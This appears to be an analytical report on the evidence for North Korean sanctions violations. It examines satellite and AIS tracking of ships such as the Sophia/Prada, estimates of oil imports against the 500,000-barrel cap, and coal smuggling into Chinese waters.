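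On 7 May 2025, at the UN Security Council's *9912th meeting*, Byrne named the Sophia as one of six foreign-flagged ships that the Open Source Centre had tracked. His team had combined high-resolution images with AIS data and, in many cases, photogrammetry (measuring objects from photographs). He said the method was similar to the Panel's. gCaptain's *U.S. Moves to Designate Six Ships in UN Bid* reports that the six ships had made at least 18 voyages, 17 of which ended in Chinese ports.

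Those destinations help rule out the possibility, which images of Nampo leave open, that a ship was carrying coal from one North Korean port to another. *Recent Activity at Nampo*, published on Arms Control Wonk, had judged coal at the Nampo terminal "almost certainly for export" even without a voyage to follow. The coal's origin is also easier to establish at Nampo than at Rajin, in the Rason zone. 38 North's *Coal Exports from Rason at Highest Levels in Years* (2025) reports large piles around a Russian-operated pier at Rajin but leaves open whether the coal was Russian or North Korean.

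The Sophia's flag is harder to follow than its name. *US to Seek UN Sanctions on Ships Taking North Korean Coal* (2025), a Reuters report on MarineLink, described the ship as Tanzanian-flagged in May 2025. The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea* (2026) reports that the ship falsely claimed the flag of Guyana at some point in 2025 and was claiming Tanzania's again by July 2026. Governments were able to treat the Sophia and the Prada as one ship because of its IMO number, 1079345.

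Officials had the ship within reach several times before anyone detained it. Chinese port inspectors cited it for 20 deficiencies in November 2024, between the two months in which satellite images showed it loading at Nampo. Russian inspectors cited it for 65 deficiencies a year later and released it after six days. Such inspections check whether a foreign ship is safe and properly run, and inspectors do not have to ask where it has been. In November 2025, six months after Byrne had named it, the ship spent about five hours at the South Korean port of Busan, having come from Nakhodka in Russia and declared Weda in Indonesia as its next stop.

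In May 2025 the United States promised to propose ships from Byrne's briefing for UN sanctions "in the coming days". It submitted seven to the 1718 Committee in December. Five were among the six listed in the briefing: the Armani, the Cartier, the Casio, the Sophia and the Yi Li 1. The sixth, the An Yu, did not appear under that name, and the Flyfree and the Mars were new. China and Russia apparently blocked the request with a hold.

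Ten governments and the European Union's diplomatic service then publicly urged the Committee to list the seven ships, calling the evidence against them clear. Their 29 May statement, the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations' *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026), also named the five ships from Byrne's April briefing. It added no new evidence, so its ten signatures should not count as ten confirmations of the images. Some of the governments may have had their own evidence, since the American representative had told the Council in April that the Centre's findings matched what the United States had been tracking for months.

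South Korea was one of the signatories, and the Prada had already been in its port of Pyeongtaek for eleven weeks. PortNews and Baird Maritime's *South Korea detains foreign cargo ship for breaching UN sanctions* both give 13 March as the arrival date, while The Maritime Executive gives 21 March. The joint statement did not mention that the ship was there. The South Korean foreign ministry confirmed the detention only on 21 and 22 July.

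### What the inspection added

According to the ministry, several agencies jointly investigated the Prada after it arrived, because the government had received information about earlier violations. They found that the ship "had participated in activities that violated UNSC resolutions", and the government detained it. This is a stronger conclusion than a suspicion, and it came from officials who could board the ship, read the number on its hull, examine logbooks and cargo papers, question the crew and look for coal dust in the holds.

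The ministry did not say which of these things its investigators did or what they found. It gave no date, port, cargo, buyer or quantity, and The Maritime Executive noted the lack of detail. It also did not identify the source of the original information. If that source was the Open Source Centre's images, and the investigators relied mainly on them, the official finding does not independently confirm the satellite evidence. The finding is much stronger if they found a logbook entry or a bill of lading (a carrier's receipt, which names the cargo and the loading port), but the public can't tell which is the case. The inspection publicly added only a detention and the judgment of a government with access to the ship.

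A fuller account might give the type and weight of the cargo. In April 2025 NK News, a specialist news site on North Korea, reported that authorities had found that the unflagged Sunrise 1 carried 5,020 tons of North Korean iron ore. A figure that exact probably came from cargo papers or a measurement on board, since an analyst could only roughly estimate a load from a satellite image. A prompt seizure also helps, because inspectors can sample and weigh a cargo that is still aboard. The Prada reached Pyeongtaek more than a year after the loadings that satellites had recorded, and that coal was presumably long gone. Cambodia, by contrast, seized three ships that were carrying North Korean cargo, according to an American government document described in The Korea Herald's *Cambodia seized 3 vessels carrying N. Korean cargo* (2026).

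### Why the Panel wrote letters

The UN Panel of Experts could seldom inspect a ship, so it relied on letters to learn what images could not show, above all who was responsible. In February 2018 the Belize-flagged tanker Wan Heng 11 was seen from a Japanese aircraft beside a North Korean vessel at night. The sighting could not show who controlled the tanker, but records linked it and several other suspect ships to front companies in Hong Kong (Taipei Times, 2018).

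Such records often lead to another company that exists mainly on paper. Equasis, a public database of ship records, lists the Prada's owner as Zhongxiang Shipping and its manager as a firm in Hong Kong. The Maritime Executive describes Zhongxiang as a shell company in the Marshall Islands. Neither entry shows who ordered the voyages to Nampo or who was paid for the coal. A manager's reply might show this if it named whoever had hired the ship. An owner could also show that it had sold the vessel before the image was taken.

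Flag states can confirm whether a ship is on their register. The Prada falsely claimed the flag of Guyana, and the quickest way to establish that is to ask Guyana. Insurers also hold records, because a ship needs insurance to trade normally and its insurer will want to know who it is dealing with. Insurers can also use their contracts to change how ships behave. In March 2019 the Panel recommended that insurers and oil companies write an "AIS switch-off clause" into contracts for at-risk ships in the region, according to a shipping advisory from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC.

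Documents need checking as carefully as signals do. The Diplomat's *Anatomy of a North Korean Coal Smuggling Operation* (2020) lists fraudulent bills of lading among the smugglers' usual tools, along with front companies and frequent changes of flag. Papers that list a cargo's origin as Russia may be forged, or they may be genuine papers for North Korean coal that smugglers first unloaded in Russia. An investigator therefore has to ask the port or company named on a document whether it issued the document, and on what basis.

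Writing to the accused also lets them give an innocent explanation that the investigator has missed. In its 2020 report, the Panel recommended sanctions on the Chinese-flagged Yun Hong 8, which it said had called at Nampo at least ten times between February and October 2019 and delivered refined petroleum. Some direct deliveries are lawful, so China's answer mattered. China questioned "the serious lack of accuracy of the relevant information" (Taipei Times, 2020). That reply did not refute the port calls, but it showed the Committee that China disputed the facts, not only their legality.

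The Open Source Centre can write letters too, but no resolution urges states to answer it. Two of the ships in Byrne's briefing of April 2026, the Orion and the Ostrov Antsiferova, sailed under the Russian flag, so Russia could have consulted its own register and questioned the owners. Its representative did not mention either ship to the Council, and said that Byrne represented a body "deeply embedded in the British military political establishment".

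## Estimating oil imports against the 500,000-barrel cap

Every estimate of North Korea's unreported oil imports that shows its working uses the same multiplication:

barrels delivered = deliveries seen × deadweight tonnage × laden fraction × barrels per tonne

Deadweight tonnage is the total weight a ship can carry, and the laden fraction is the share of that capacity that analysts assume held cargo. Analysts count deliveries using satellite images and tracking data, and look up each tanker's deadweight in shipping databases. They have to assume the laden fraction and the number of barrels per tonne unless somebody has seen the cargo papers. Because tankers differ in size, analysts estimate each delivery separately and add up the results.

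The North Korean tanker Paek Yang San 1 is a simple example. The European Union put its operator under sanctions for carrying fuel from Russia, and PortNews reports the EU's figures as a deadweight of 4,989 tonnes and a cargo of 33,676 barrels when loaded to 90 per cent. Ninety per cent of 4,989 is 4,490 tonnes, so the EU must have used 7.5 barrels per tonne, which is about right for diesel. Cargo can't fill the whole deadweight, because that figure also covers the ship's own fuel, water and stores. In these estimates, "fully laden" generally means loaded to 90 per cent.

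The Paek Yang San 1 unloaded at Nampo in February 2023. It could have carried 33,676 barrels, but the EU does not claim that anyone measured the amount unloaded. If the ship was a third full, it delivered about 12,500 barrels. This one port call therefore used between 2.5 and 6.7 per cent of the annual cap.

### The 89 deliveries of 2018

In July 2018 the United States gave the UN Panel of Experts a list of 89 tanker calls at North Korean ports between 1 January and 30 May, which the Panel printed as an annex to its March 2019 report. For each call, the list gives the port, the ship's name and deadweight, and the month of arrival. Seventy-one of the calls were at Nampo. The Nam San 8, which Japanese sailors photographed in July 2018 with hoses running to another ship, appears twice.

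The ships on the list averaged about 2,200 tonnes, and the 89 calls add up to 197,349 tonnes of deadweight. The United States did not claim to know how full the tankers were. It worked out three cases, all at 7.7 barrels per tonne:

- One-third laden, they delivered 506,529 barrels.
- Half laden, they delivered 759,794 barrels.
- At 90 per cent, they delivered 1,367,629 barrels, nearly three times the cap.

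All three totals are over 500,000 barrels, and the United States concluded that North Korea had used up its allowance for the year by the end of May. But the lowest, the one-third total, is only 1.3 per cent over the cap, and it would fall to about 494,000 barrels if the largest tanker on the list, the Wan Heng 11, had made one fewer call. The Panel noticed that the United States had divided by three in July but multiplied by 0.33 in a second submission in September. Applying 0.33 to the first list gives about 501,500 barrels, which is over the cap by less than the cargo of one small tanker.

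The number of barrels per tonne matters just as much at this end of the range. A barrel is a unit of volume, so a tonne of light fuel fills more barrels than a tonne of heavy fuel. The next table applies five conversion rates to the same 89 calls.

| Barrels per tonne | One-third laden | Half laden | 90% laden | Laden fraction at which the cap is reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 (heavy fuel oil) | 421,000 | 632,000 | 1,137,000 | 39.6% |
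| 7.5 (the EU's rate) | 493,000 | 740,000 | 1,332,000 | 33.8% |
| 7.7 (the American rate) | 507,000 | 760,000 | 1,368,000 | 32.9% |
| 8.0 (an average of products) | 526,000 | 789,000 | 1,421,000 | 31.7% |
| 8.4 (gasoline) | 553,000 | 829,000 | 1,492,000 | 30.2% |

Estimated imports exceed the cap at every rate if the tankers were half full, but not at the EU's rate if they were one-third full. The finding for early 2018 therefore depends on whether the tankers were, on average, more than about a third full.

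The September submission added 59 calls between 1 June and 18 August, for a total of at least 148. It estimated that the tankers would have delivered almost six times the cap if fully laden. That would require the summer tankers to have been much larger, averaging roughly 25,000 barrels per call, compared with about 15,400 for the earlier calls.

### How full the tankers were

According to the UN Panel of Experts, the United States explained in 2019 that the one-third case was the likely minimum cargo for a profitable tanker voyage, which makes it a lower bound rather than a best estimate. A tanker carrying 700 tonnes burns nearly as much fuel as one carrying 2,000 and needs the same crew, and its owner runs the same risk of having it seized.

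North Korean tankers may not always have filled up. In 2018 they got most of their smuggled oil at sea, often from small vessels, and several small loads may add up to less than a full one. On 13 and 14 May 2019, for example, the North Korean An San 1, of about 3,000 tonnes, took on fuel from small boats in the East China Sea, in transfers that averaged an hour and a half. But taking several loads could also be a sign that tankers did fill up. The Panel published a photograph from March 2019 in which one feeder vessel approaches the tanker Saebyol with its hoses ready while another, apparently empty, pulls away. A crew that waits for the next feeder is probably trying to fill its tanks.

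The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, assumed that tankers were 70 per cent full, a compromise between emptier ships that loaded at sea and fuller ones that sailed straight to Nampo. It estimated refined oil imports at 7,410 barrels a day in 2018 and 10,156 in 2019. That is about 2.7 million barrels for 2018 and 3.7 million for 2019, more than five and seven times the cap. The 70 per cent figure is still an assumption, but it is a more natural central estimate than either end of the American range.

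The Panel's reports from this period include only two measured cargoes. Singapore told the Panel that the Viet Tin 01, a Vietnamese-flagged tanker that unloaded at Nampo in February 2019, had carried 5,108 barrels, enough to fill about 30 per cent of an average ship on the 2018 list. The illegal transfer to the Yuk Tung in October 2018 came to 57,623 barrels, far more than any tanker on that list could hold. Two cargoes are too few to estimate an average load, but they show that loads varied widely.

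The United States also supplied satellite images of three North Korean tankers at an unloading buoy off Nampo, one each from June, July and August 2018, and stated that all three were fully loaded. A loaded ship sits lower in the water, and an image taken at an angle can show how much of the hull is exposed. However, the United States chose these three port calls out of 148. A random sample of arrivals, with the hull's height above the water measured before and after unloading, would have been much better evidence about the other 145.

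### Calls that nobody saw, and calls that were not imports

The American count was "at least" 89 deliveries because satellites miss some. The Viet Tin 01 reached Nampo on 26 February 2019 and left the next day, so two cloudy days would have hidden its visit from an optical satellite. A tanker count also leaves out fuel that arrives from China and Russia by rail or road, and oil carried on dry-cargo ships. Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* (2023) reports that the UN Panel of Experts found North Korea had fitted out some dry-cargo ships to carry oil. Including the missed fuel would raise the import estimate.

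The estimate may also be too high. The 2018 list treats every port call as a separate cargo, but a tanker can unload part of its oil at one port and the rest at another. The Sam Ma 2, a ship of 1,731 tonnes, appears three times in April 2018, twice at Chongjin and once at Hamhung, both on the east coast. If those were stops on one voyage, the list counts the cargo three times. They may equally have been three voyages, since the list gives the month of each call but not the date.

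Some tankers may also have been moving fuel between North Korean ports. The list has 18 calls at ports other than Nampo, all on the east coast, which make up 18 per cent of the total deadweight. If all of these were domestic trips or second stops, the remaining ships would have to be about 40 per cent laden, instead of 33, to reach the cap. At 90 per cent laden, they would still bring in more than twice the cap. Such errors could therefore put the lowest American estimate below the cap, but not the highest.

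Refined petroleum is by far the most likely cargo for the ships that tied up at Nampo's unloading buoys. The United States argued that the ships were built for refined products and that Nampo's terminals were set up to handle them. An underwater pipeline runs from the buoys to storage tanks, and there is a filling station for tanker trucks. The cargo could also have been crude oil, which counts against a different limit. The operator of the Panama-flagged Shang Yuan Bao, whose bow had been painted with a false name before it met the North Korean tanker Paek Ma in May 2018, gave the Panel a less plausible explanation, that the North Koreans had asked for fresh water as humanitarian aid.

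### The estimates from 2019 to 2022

Later submissions used the same method with different numbers and, in 2022, a different lowest case. The last column of the table below gives the laden fraction at which each set of deliveries reaches 500,000 barrels. This calculation uses the published totals, treats "fully laden" as 90 per cent, and excludes the deliveries that governments reported.

| Period | Who made the estimate | Deliveries | Barrels | Laden fraction at which the cap is reached |
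|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2018 | United States | 89 | 507,000 to 1.37 million | 33% |
| 1 January to 23 April 2019 | United States, with 25 other states in support | 70 | up to 1.09 million | 41% |
| January to October 2019 | United States | 64 by foreign tankers, plus those by North Korean ones | almost 1.5 million to almost 4 million | about 12% |
| January to September 2020 | One unnamed state | – | almost 4.5 million | about 10% |
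| 2021 | Ten states | 18 | 323,000 | not reached |
| 2021, with ships waiting to unload | Ten states | 18, plus the waiting ships | 526,000 | 86% |
| January to August 2022 | 52 states | 45 | nearly 800,000 | about 57% |

By the autumn of 2019, the assumed laden fraction hardly affected whether estimated imports exceeded the cap, because larger foreign tankers had begun sailing straight to Nampo. The UN Panel of Experts' March 2020 report cites one government's estimate that foreign ships alone delivered between 560,000 barrels (if 33 per cent laden) and 1.531 million barrels (if 90 per cent laden) in ten months. With North Korean tankers included, the whole fleet would have had to sail nearly nine-tenths empty to stay under the cap, and no owner would run ships that way.

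The largest estimate, for 2020, is hard to reconcile with that year's Covid-19 border closures, which the UN Panel of Experts wrote in March 2021 had "severely limited" both lawful and illicit trade. Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says* gives a figure of almost 4.5 million barrels, or about half a million a month, a higher rate than the highest American estimate for 2019. Larger foreign tankers and an exception to the closures for fuel could each explain some of the difference. The Panel's own summary was more guarded, repeating an unnamed state's conclusion that shipments had exceeded the cap "by several times". Even if the estimate was four times too high, imports were still over the cap.

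The evidence that imports exceeded the cap is weakest for 2021. The ten states submitted images of 18 deliveries, which come to 323,000 barrels if the tankers were 90 per cent full. Adding the 38,300 barrels that governments had reported brings the total to about 361,000, well short of 500,000. The ten states exceeded the cap only by also counting ships that satellites had photographed waiting to unload. Those ships had probably come to make deliveries, but the images do not show any. Even with them and the reported barrels included, the tankers had to be about 79 per cent full on average for the total to reach the cap. The submission dates from December, so it may also have missed deliveries at the end of the year, when the Panel saw a sharp rise. A breach in 2021 is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it.

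For 2022, 52 states counted 45 tanker deliveries in eight months. Global Trade Review reports their argument that imports would have broken the cap even if the tankers were only 60 per cent full, a load they considered neither financially nor logistically sound. The lowest case in 2018 and 2019 had been one-third full. At that load, the 45 deliveries come to about 296,000 barrels, which would not have breached the cap by August. The 52 states may well have been right that nobody sends out a tanker 60 per cent full. If so, the earlier one-third case was an extreme concession, and the threshold for proof changed between submissions.

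The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team wrote in 2025 that the Panel, whose last report came out in March 2024, had repeatedly pointed to a breach in every year since 2018. But the Panel said it lacked definitive evidence of a breach in 2018, and the figures for 2021 don't support the claim either. In its reports on 2018 to 2020, the Panel generally attributed the import totals to the governments that had calculated them, but others tend to leave out this attribution when they quote the totals. BNN Bloomberg (2019), for example, credited the Panel with finding that North Korea had imported as much as seven and a half times the permitted amount in 2018.

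### Russian supply in 2024 and 2025

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that the Open Source Centre and the BBC counted 43 arrivals by North Korean tankers at an oil terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October 2024. They estimated that the tankers, more than a dozen in all, had supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels. That averages over 23,000 barrels per visit, which a tanker of about 3,500 tonnes can carry when full, and the Paek Yang San 1 is larger than that.

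Counting tankers at the loading terminal removes some of the doubts about counts at Nampo. A tanker has one obvious reason to visit an oil terminal, the supplier is known, and a crew collecting fuel has little reason to leave with half a load. The volume is still estimated from the size of the ships, but the estimate would have to be more than twice the real amount for North Korea to have stayed within the cap.

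South Korea's National Intelligence Service has made the largest claim for any recent year, putting North Korea's 2025 refined oil imports from China and Russia at more than seven times the cap, or over 3.5 million barrels. Yu Yong-weon, an opposition member of parliament, made the figure public, as reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). He used the assessment to criticize the South Korean government for not imposing new sanctions. The total is close to Asan's estimate for 2019, so it is not outlandish, but the article gives no delivery count, laden fraction or images, and nobody outside the agency can check the figure.

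### Tonnes, barrels and the official total

Governments report their deliveries to the 1718 Committee in tonnes, but the cap is in barrels, and resolution 2397 does not give a conversion rate for refined products. For crude oil, it gives a limit in both units, which implies 7.619 barrels per tonne. The UN Panel of Experts used that rate for the deliveries reported for 2019. Russia had declared 30,886 tonnes up to the end of November and China 22,739 tonnes, for a total of 408,576 barrels. The Panel noted that the industry's usual rate for a mix of products, 8.0, would give a higher figure, and that a couple of its experts disagreed with the basis of the calculation.

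The choice of conversion rate from tonnes to barrels can decide whether the Committee's secretary must send the warnings due at 75 and 90 per cent of the cap. At 6.4 barrels per tonne, the rate for heavy fuel oil, the 2019 deliveries come to 69 per cent of the cap, which triggers no warning. At the crude-oil rate they come to 82 per cent. If all of it had been gasoline, the deliveries would have come to just over 90 per cent.

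The Panel recommended that the Committee agree on a single rate for converting tonnes to barrels, and had to repeat the recommendation in March 2020. It also asked the Committee to publish each delivery in barrels as soon as a government reported it. The Panel's reports up to 2020 record no agreed rate, although accounts of later years express the official total as a share of the cap, which requires a conversion.

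The official totals have risen and fallen with little relation to the estimates. NK News reported in *Russian fuel exports to North Korea remain high in January* (2019) that Russia had declared nearly 6,000 tonnes for the month, and described the declared amounts as a fraction of the real inflow. Global Trade Review puts the reported total for 2021 at 7.67 per cent of the cap. The reported total for 2024 was about 60 per cent of the cap, or 300,000 barrels, while the Open Source Centre estimated a million or more.

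Adding reported and estimated deliveries together is reasonable, but it can count some fuel twice. If a North Korean tanker loads at a Russian port and Russia reports the sale, the same cargo may appear in both the official total and a satellite count. This does not affect the conclusion for 2024, because the tankers' estimated million barrels exceed the cap on their own. It does matter for the American submission of June 2019, because seventy deliveries at one-third laden come to only about 405,000 barrels. The total passed the cap once the United States added the roughly 177,000 barrels that China and Russia had reported by then.

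Fuel prices and fuel use provide a check that does not depend on tracking ships. In August 2019 the UN Panel of Experts observed that gasoline and diesel prices inside North Korea were generally stable, which suggested there was no shortage. Von Hippel and Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, an American research group, estimated the country's supply of and demand for oil products in the years up to 2017, and thought it likely that fuel was entering by routes that customs statistics did not record. Both findings are consistent with large unreported imports but do not show how large they were, since stocks, domestic refining of crude and weak demand could also keep prices steady.

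### The dispute in the 1718 Committee

On 30 July 2018, Russia responded by asking how the United States had arrived at its projection. It said that by the amounts reported to the Committee, the cap had not been reached, so there were no grounds for suspending deliveries. On 17 September the United States extended its list of port calls to 148 and increased its images and storyboards to ten, including three sequences showing tankers going out to a transfer at sea and returning to port. Four days later Russia called the American information "fragmentary", said that "computer modelling" was not enough to justify ending fuel exports for the year, and asked for a full investigation by the Panel.

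The Russian objection was partly sound. The lowest American case did depend on an assumption, and a one per cent margin is too small to justify cutting off a country's fuel. The argument that only reported deliveries count towards the cap was much weaker. Smugglers don't report their deliveries, so under that reading no amount of smuggling could reach the cap. The resolution limits all the oil that enters the country, declared or not.

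Russia wanted the Panel to decide the matter, but the Panel's experts said only that if the American account was accurate, North Korea was in violation and all states would have to stop deliveries at once, according to an AP report carried by Newstalk ZB. Even this position took time to become public. According to Security Council Report, Council members could not agree to publish the Panel's midterm report, due in September 2018, after the United States accused Russia of interfering in the Panel's work and Russia denied it. The list of 89 calls was officially published in March 2019, after the year it covered had ended.

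In June 2019 the United States tried again with 25 co-signatories. It asked the Committee to tell all 193 UN members that North Korea had broken the cap, and to show on its website that the year's quota was filled, CBS News reported. Russia thought a decision "premature", and China wanted "more evidence and information". A year later, after 43 states had submitted figures for the first five months of 2020, Russia and China said the figures rested on "assumptions and estimations". The United States called the evidence robust in quality and quantity, according to the UN Panel of Experts. The Committee works by consensus, so the two countries' objections were enough to block action.

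Whether imports had reached the cap mattered much less than the heated argument over it suggests. The smuggled deliveries were illegal whatever the total, so a finding that the cap had been reached would only have added a halt to the deliveries that were still lawful. In 2019 the declared suppliers were Russia and China, so the halt would have affected them.

By the end of that year the objection about assumptions no longer held. Russia and China had reported deliveries of about 408,600 barrels at the Panel's conversion rate, which left 91,400 under the cap. The tanker Sen Lin 01 made fifteen known calls at Nampo, and 800 tonnes per call would have been enough to exceed the cap. All but the smallest tankers on the 2018 list could carry more than that. Evidence of the ship's deliveries came from Sierra Leone as well as Washington. In December 2019 that country's maritime administration notified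 the Committee of fuel shipments to North Korea by five of its vessels, including the Sen Lin 01, which had flown its flag. It had reported none of them within the thirty days that the resolution allows.

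## Coal exports and the dispute over images from Chinese waters

UN sanctions ban North Korea from exporting any coal except Russian coal shipped through Rajin, so even one other cargo is a violation. The dispute over coal has therefore been about particular ships, while the dispute over oil, which North Korea is allowed to import in limited amounts, was largely about totals. The coal dispute has mostly involved China, which was the main buyer. The UN Panel of Experts published images of North Korean ships off the Chinese coast, where Chinese officials could have boarded them.

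### From the Taedong River to the Chinese coast

The main loading point is Nampo, on the Taedong River, about 15 kilometres upstream of a barrage that every ship from the sea must pass. Songnim, another coal port, is farther upstream. Sayari, which sells data on companies and their ships, reproduces an image of the Lucky Star loading coal there on 27 October 2018. According to Arms Control Wonk, crews switched off their AIS sets when they entered North Korean waters to load banned goods.

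The coal then reached China in several ways:

- Some ships sailed straight into a Chinese port. Windward reproduces images, annotated by the Panel, of a delivery to Lianyungang, halfway between Shanghai and the Shandong peninsula.
- Others anchored offshore and passed their coal to another vessel. The Diplomat describes a meeting on 5 September 2019, about 40 kilometres from port, between the Yun Zhou 9 and two ships that had loaded in North Korea a few days earlier. A satellite image shows the three ships among large floating platforms with crews on board, built for moving cargo between vessels.
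- In 2019, barges with their own engines began carrying coal directly. Inquirer's *North Korea flouts sanctions through China shipping* reports 47 such shipments between May and August to ports on Hangzhou Bay, just south of Shanghai.

The anchorages off Ningbo-Zhoushan, at the mouth of the same bay, became the best-known stop on the route. Nichols reports in *Photos Capture North Korea Ships Sanctions Busting in Chinese Waters* that a photograph in the Panel's 2020 report shows eight North Korean vessels, several loaded with coal, anchored there on 10 October 2019. Another photograph, from 20 August, shows a North Korean ship transferring coal to a second vessel near Lianyungang.

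38 North's *A Snapshot of North Korea's Supply Chain Coal Activity* (2019) cites reports that ships also took coal from Nampo, Wonsan and Chongjin to the Russian ports of Nakhodka and Kholmsk, where Russian ships picked it up for buyers in Japan and South Korea. Local companies charged $2 a ton for documents that listed the coal as Russian, according to The Maritime Executive's *North Korea Flouts UN Sanctions on Oil, Coal*.

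### How much coal, and who counted it

The UN Panel of Experts' 2019 report described a "massive increase" in illegal transfers of oil and coal at sea. Its 2020 report cited an unnamed government's figure for North Korea's coal exports between January and August 2019: 3.7 million tonnes, worth about $370 million. The same government estimated that 2.8 million tonnes of this went by ship-to-ship transfer to Chinese barges.

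| Period | Coal exports by sea | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2019 | 3.7 million tonnes, worth about $370 million | One unnamed government |
| From late July 2020 | "largely suspended" | The Panel |
| July to December 2021 | Rising, but "still at relatively low levels" | The Panel |
| 2025 | About 1.5 million tonnes | South Korea's intelligence service |

The value given for 2019 works out to exactly $100 a tonne, which suggests that someone multiplied the tonnage by an assumed price without seeing invoices. If cargoes averaged 4,500 tonnes, the size South Korean investigators later established for one shipment, North Korea needed more than 800 loadings in eight months, or between three and four a day. That rate is high but possible with several coal ports and some much larger ships.

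Covid-19 then interrupted the trade. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) reported that coal shipments appeared to have largely stopped in late July 2020. Its next annual report described a modest recovery in the second half of 2021. The recovery coincided with power shortages in China. NK Pro's *Bump in DPRK coal exports to China continues, outlasting energy crisis* counted nearly 100 ships at known coal berths between September and November, with a peak in October.

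Outsiders can check some of this evidence much more easily than the rest. The Panel credited the imagery of barges and transfers in 2019 to "a Member State", and nobody outside the Panel and that government can order the same pictures. The images of the Lianyungang delivery came from Windward and from Maxar, an American company that sells its satellite pictures, so a sceptical government could buy the Maxar image and have its own analysts examine it.

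### Five premises

The accusation against China is correct only if the ship was North Korean, its cargo was coal, it loaded the coal in North Korea and discharged it in Chinese waters, and the Chinese authorities could have known.

When a ship is not broadcasting its identity, analysts depend on its size and shape to identify it. NK News examined a vessel between 175 and 180 metres long that lay in early March at the Chinese port of Longkou, beside a conveyor leading to a coal depot. The ship left between 7 and 10 March, and on 13 March the Rina, one of North Korea's largest bulk carriers, appeared in tracking data. The dates and length fit, but bulk carriers of about 180 metres are very common, so the match is only suggestive. The port's log of arrivals would confirm or rule out the match.

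The Panel reasoned that the barges were probably Chinese, because North Korea's fleet is not known to include any. But lists of that fleet are incomplete. The Panel's 2020 report, for example, mentions a ship that its sellers had meant for scrap but that carried North Korean coal instead. Registration papers for a few of the barges would be much better evidence. If the barges were Chinese, the case against China would be stronger, because China would have had authority over them wherever they sailed.

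Analysts can see coal only through open hatches or on a quay, and from above it can resemble other dark bulk cargoes such as iron ore. But North Korean iron ore is also banned, so a shipment of it mistaken for coal would still breach sanctions. A sample from the hold or the buyer's invoice would remove the doubt about the cargo.

Showing where the ship loaded requires an earlier image. NK News' *Six month time-lapse shows continued activity at North Korean coal terminals* collected more than 70 images each of Nampo and Songnim from the first half of 2019, but cautioned that "satellite imagery alone is not evidence of sanctions breaches". The images prove that ships with open holds visited the coal terminals. An analyst has to match the hull to connect one of those ships with a vessel off Shanghai a week later. NK Pro's *The K Morning* could report only that a ship of "similar physical characteristics"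 had been at a coal terminal shortly before the K Morning sailed.

Many of the published cases are weakest on whether the ships unloaded their coal. A photograph of eight ships at anchor proves that they were there. Several had coal on board, so they had not all come empty to buy something, but a loaded ship may wait weeks for a buyer and then leave without selling its cargo. The K Morning often loitered near Shanghai for weeks and went home, seemingly without calling at any port, which is consistent with either a transfer at sea or a failed sale. Images of the same ship riding low on arrival and high on departure would show that it had unloaded. The photograph from near Lianyungang does show two vessels in the middle of a transfer.

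The phrase "Chinese waters" is also vague. A state's territorial sea extends 12 nautical miles, about 22 kilometres, from baselines that may run along its outermost islands, so a meeting 40 kilometres from port could fall inside or outside it. Whether China had to inspect the ships or needed a flag state's consent would depend on exactly where they met. The location hardly matters for barges that went on to unload in a Chinese port.

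Whether the authorities could have known depends on where the ship was. They could plausibly have missed one transfer at night on the open sea, but hardly a 175-metre ship at a pier in Longkou, since a vessel of that size needs a berth and normally a pilot, and its cargo has to pass customs. The barges are an intermediate case. They look like thousands of others in China's coastal trade, so an official might have taken the coal for domestic cargo, but inspectors had many chances to check it, with 47 arrivals in four months at a small group of ports.

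Accidents have also brought the trade to officials' attention. AMTI's *North Korea Abandons a Sanctioned Coal Smuggler on a Chinese Island* reports that a North Korean ship already under American sanctions ran aground while carrying coal on the Chinese coast, where its owners apparently abandoned it for scrap. Someone in China must have dealt with the ship and its cargo. 38 North's *Coal Smuggling and the Increase in North Korean Accidents at Sea* (2020) concludes that several North Korean ships lost or damaged in 2019 had been smuggling coal. It used International Maritime Organization records, which don't depend on satellites or on matching hulls.

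### What China's answers dispute

Three of the answers China gave in the disputes over oil and sand can also be applied to coal. The broadest is that China fully enforces the sanctions. The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea side-steps sanctions in 'unprecedented' operation with China* reports this position in its coverage of Chinese vessels that dredged sand in a North Korean bay. This answer does not dispute the first four premises. A state can enforce the rules diligently and still miss a ship, so the answer works only as a reply to the charge that officials could have known and did nothing. Inspection records would support it. If Chinese officers boarded any of the eight ships off Ningbo-Zhoushan, a dated report of what they found would be stronger evidence than the general assurance.

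In 2020 China complained that the Panel's information about a tanker was inaccurate. The same complaint about a coal ship could mean that the Panel had the wrong vessel, cargo or location. China is well placed to correct any of these errors, for example by using its coastal radar data to show where the ship was that day. Unless a complaint identifies the error, investigators have nothing to check.

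China and Russia's request for "more conclusive evidence" about the oil cap had some force against the lowest oil estimate for 2018. The same objection has much less force for coal, because the limit is zero. A photograph of one transfer near Lianyungang is evidence of a violation whether North Korea shipped 3.7 million tonnes or half that amount. The total does matter for estimating how much money the trade earned.

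### When officials had the ship

The Wise Honest was one of North Korea's largest bulk carriers. A satellite photographed it at Nampo in March 2018, seven months after its last AIS signal, and in early April Indonesia detained it with about 25,000 tonnes of coal on board. Because Indonesian officials had the ship, its captain and its papers, they could identify the ship and its cargo without relying on the ship's length or the cargo's colour.

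The papers also led investigators to the payments. American prosecutors alleged that the people behind the voyage had passed more than $750,000 through accounts at an American bank in connection with this one shipment. Satellites could not have detected these payments, which gave the United States grounds to act against the ship in its own courts. It seized the Wise Honest in May 2019. The coal was worth about $3 million, or roughly $120 a tonne, so the price used in the 2019 estimate was close.

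The case also tested the satellite evidence. The image had placed the ship at a North Korean coal port, and inspectors found the coal. But one success is weak evidence of how often such inferences are wrong, because states tend to stop ships they already have good reason to suspect and seldom publicize searches that find nothing.

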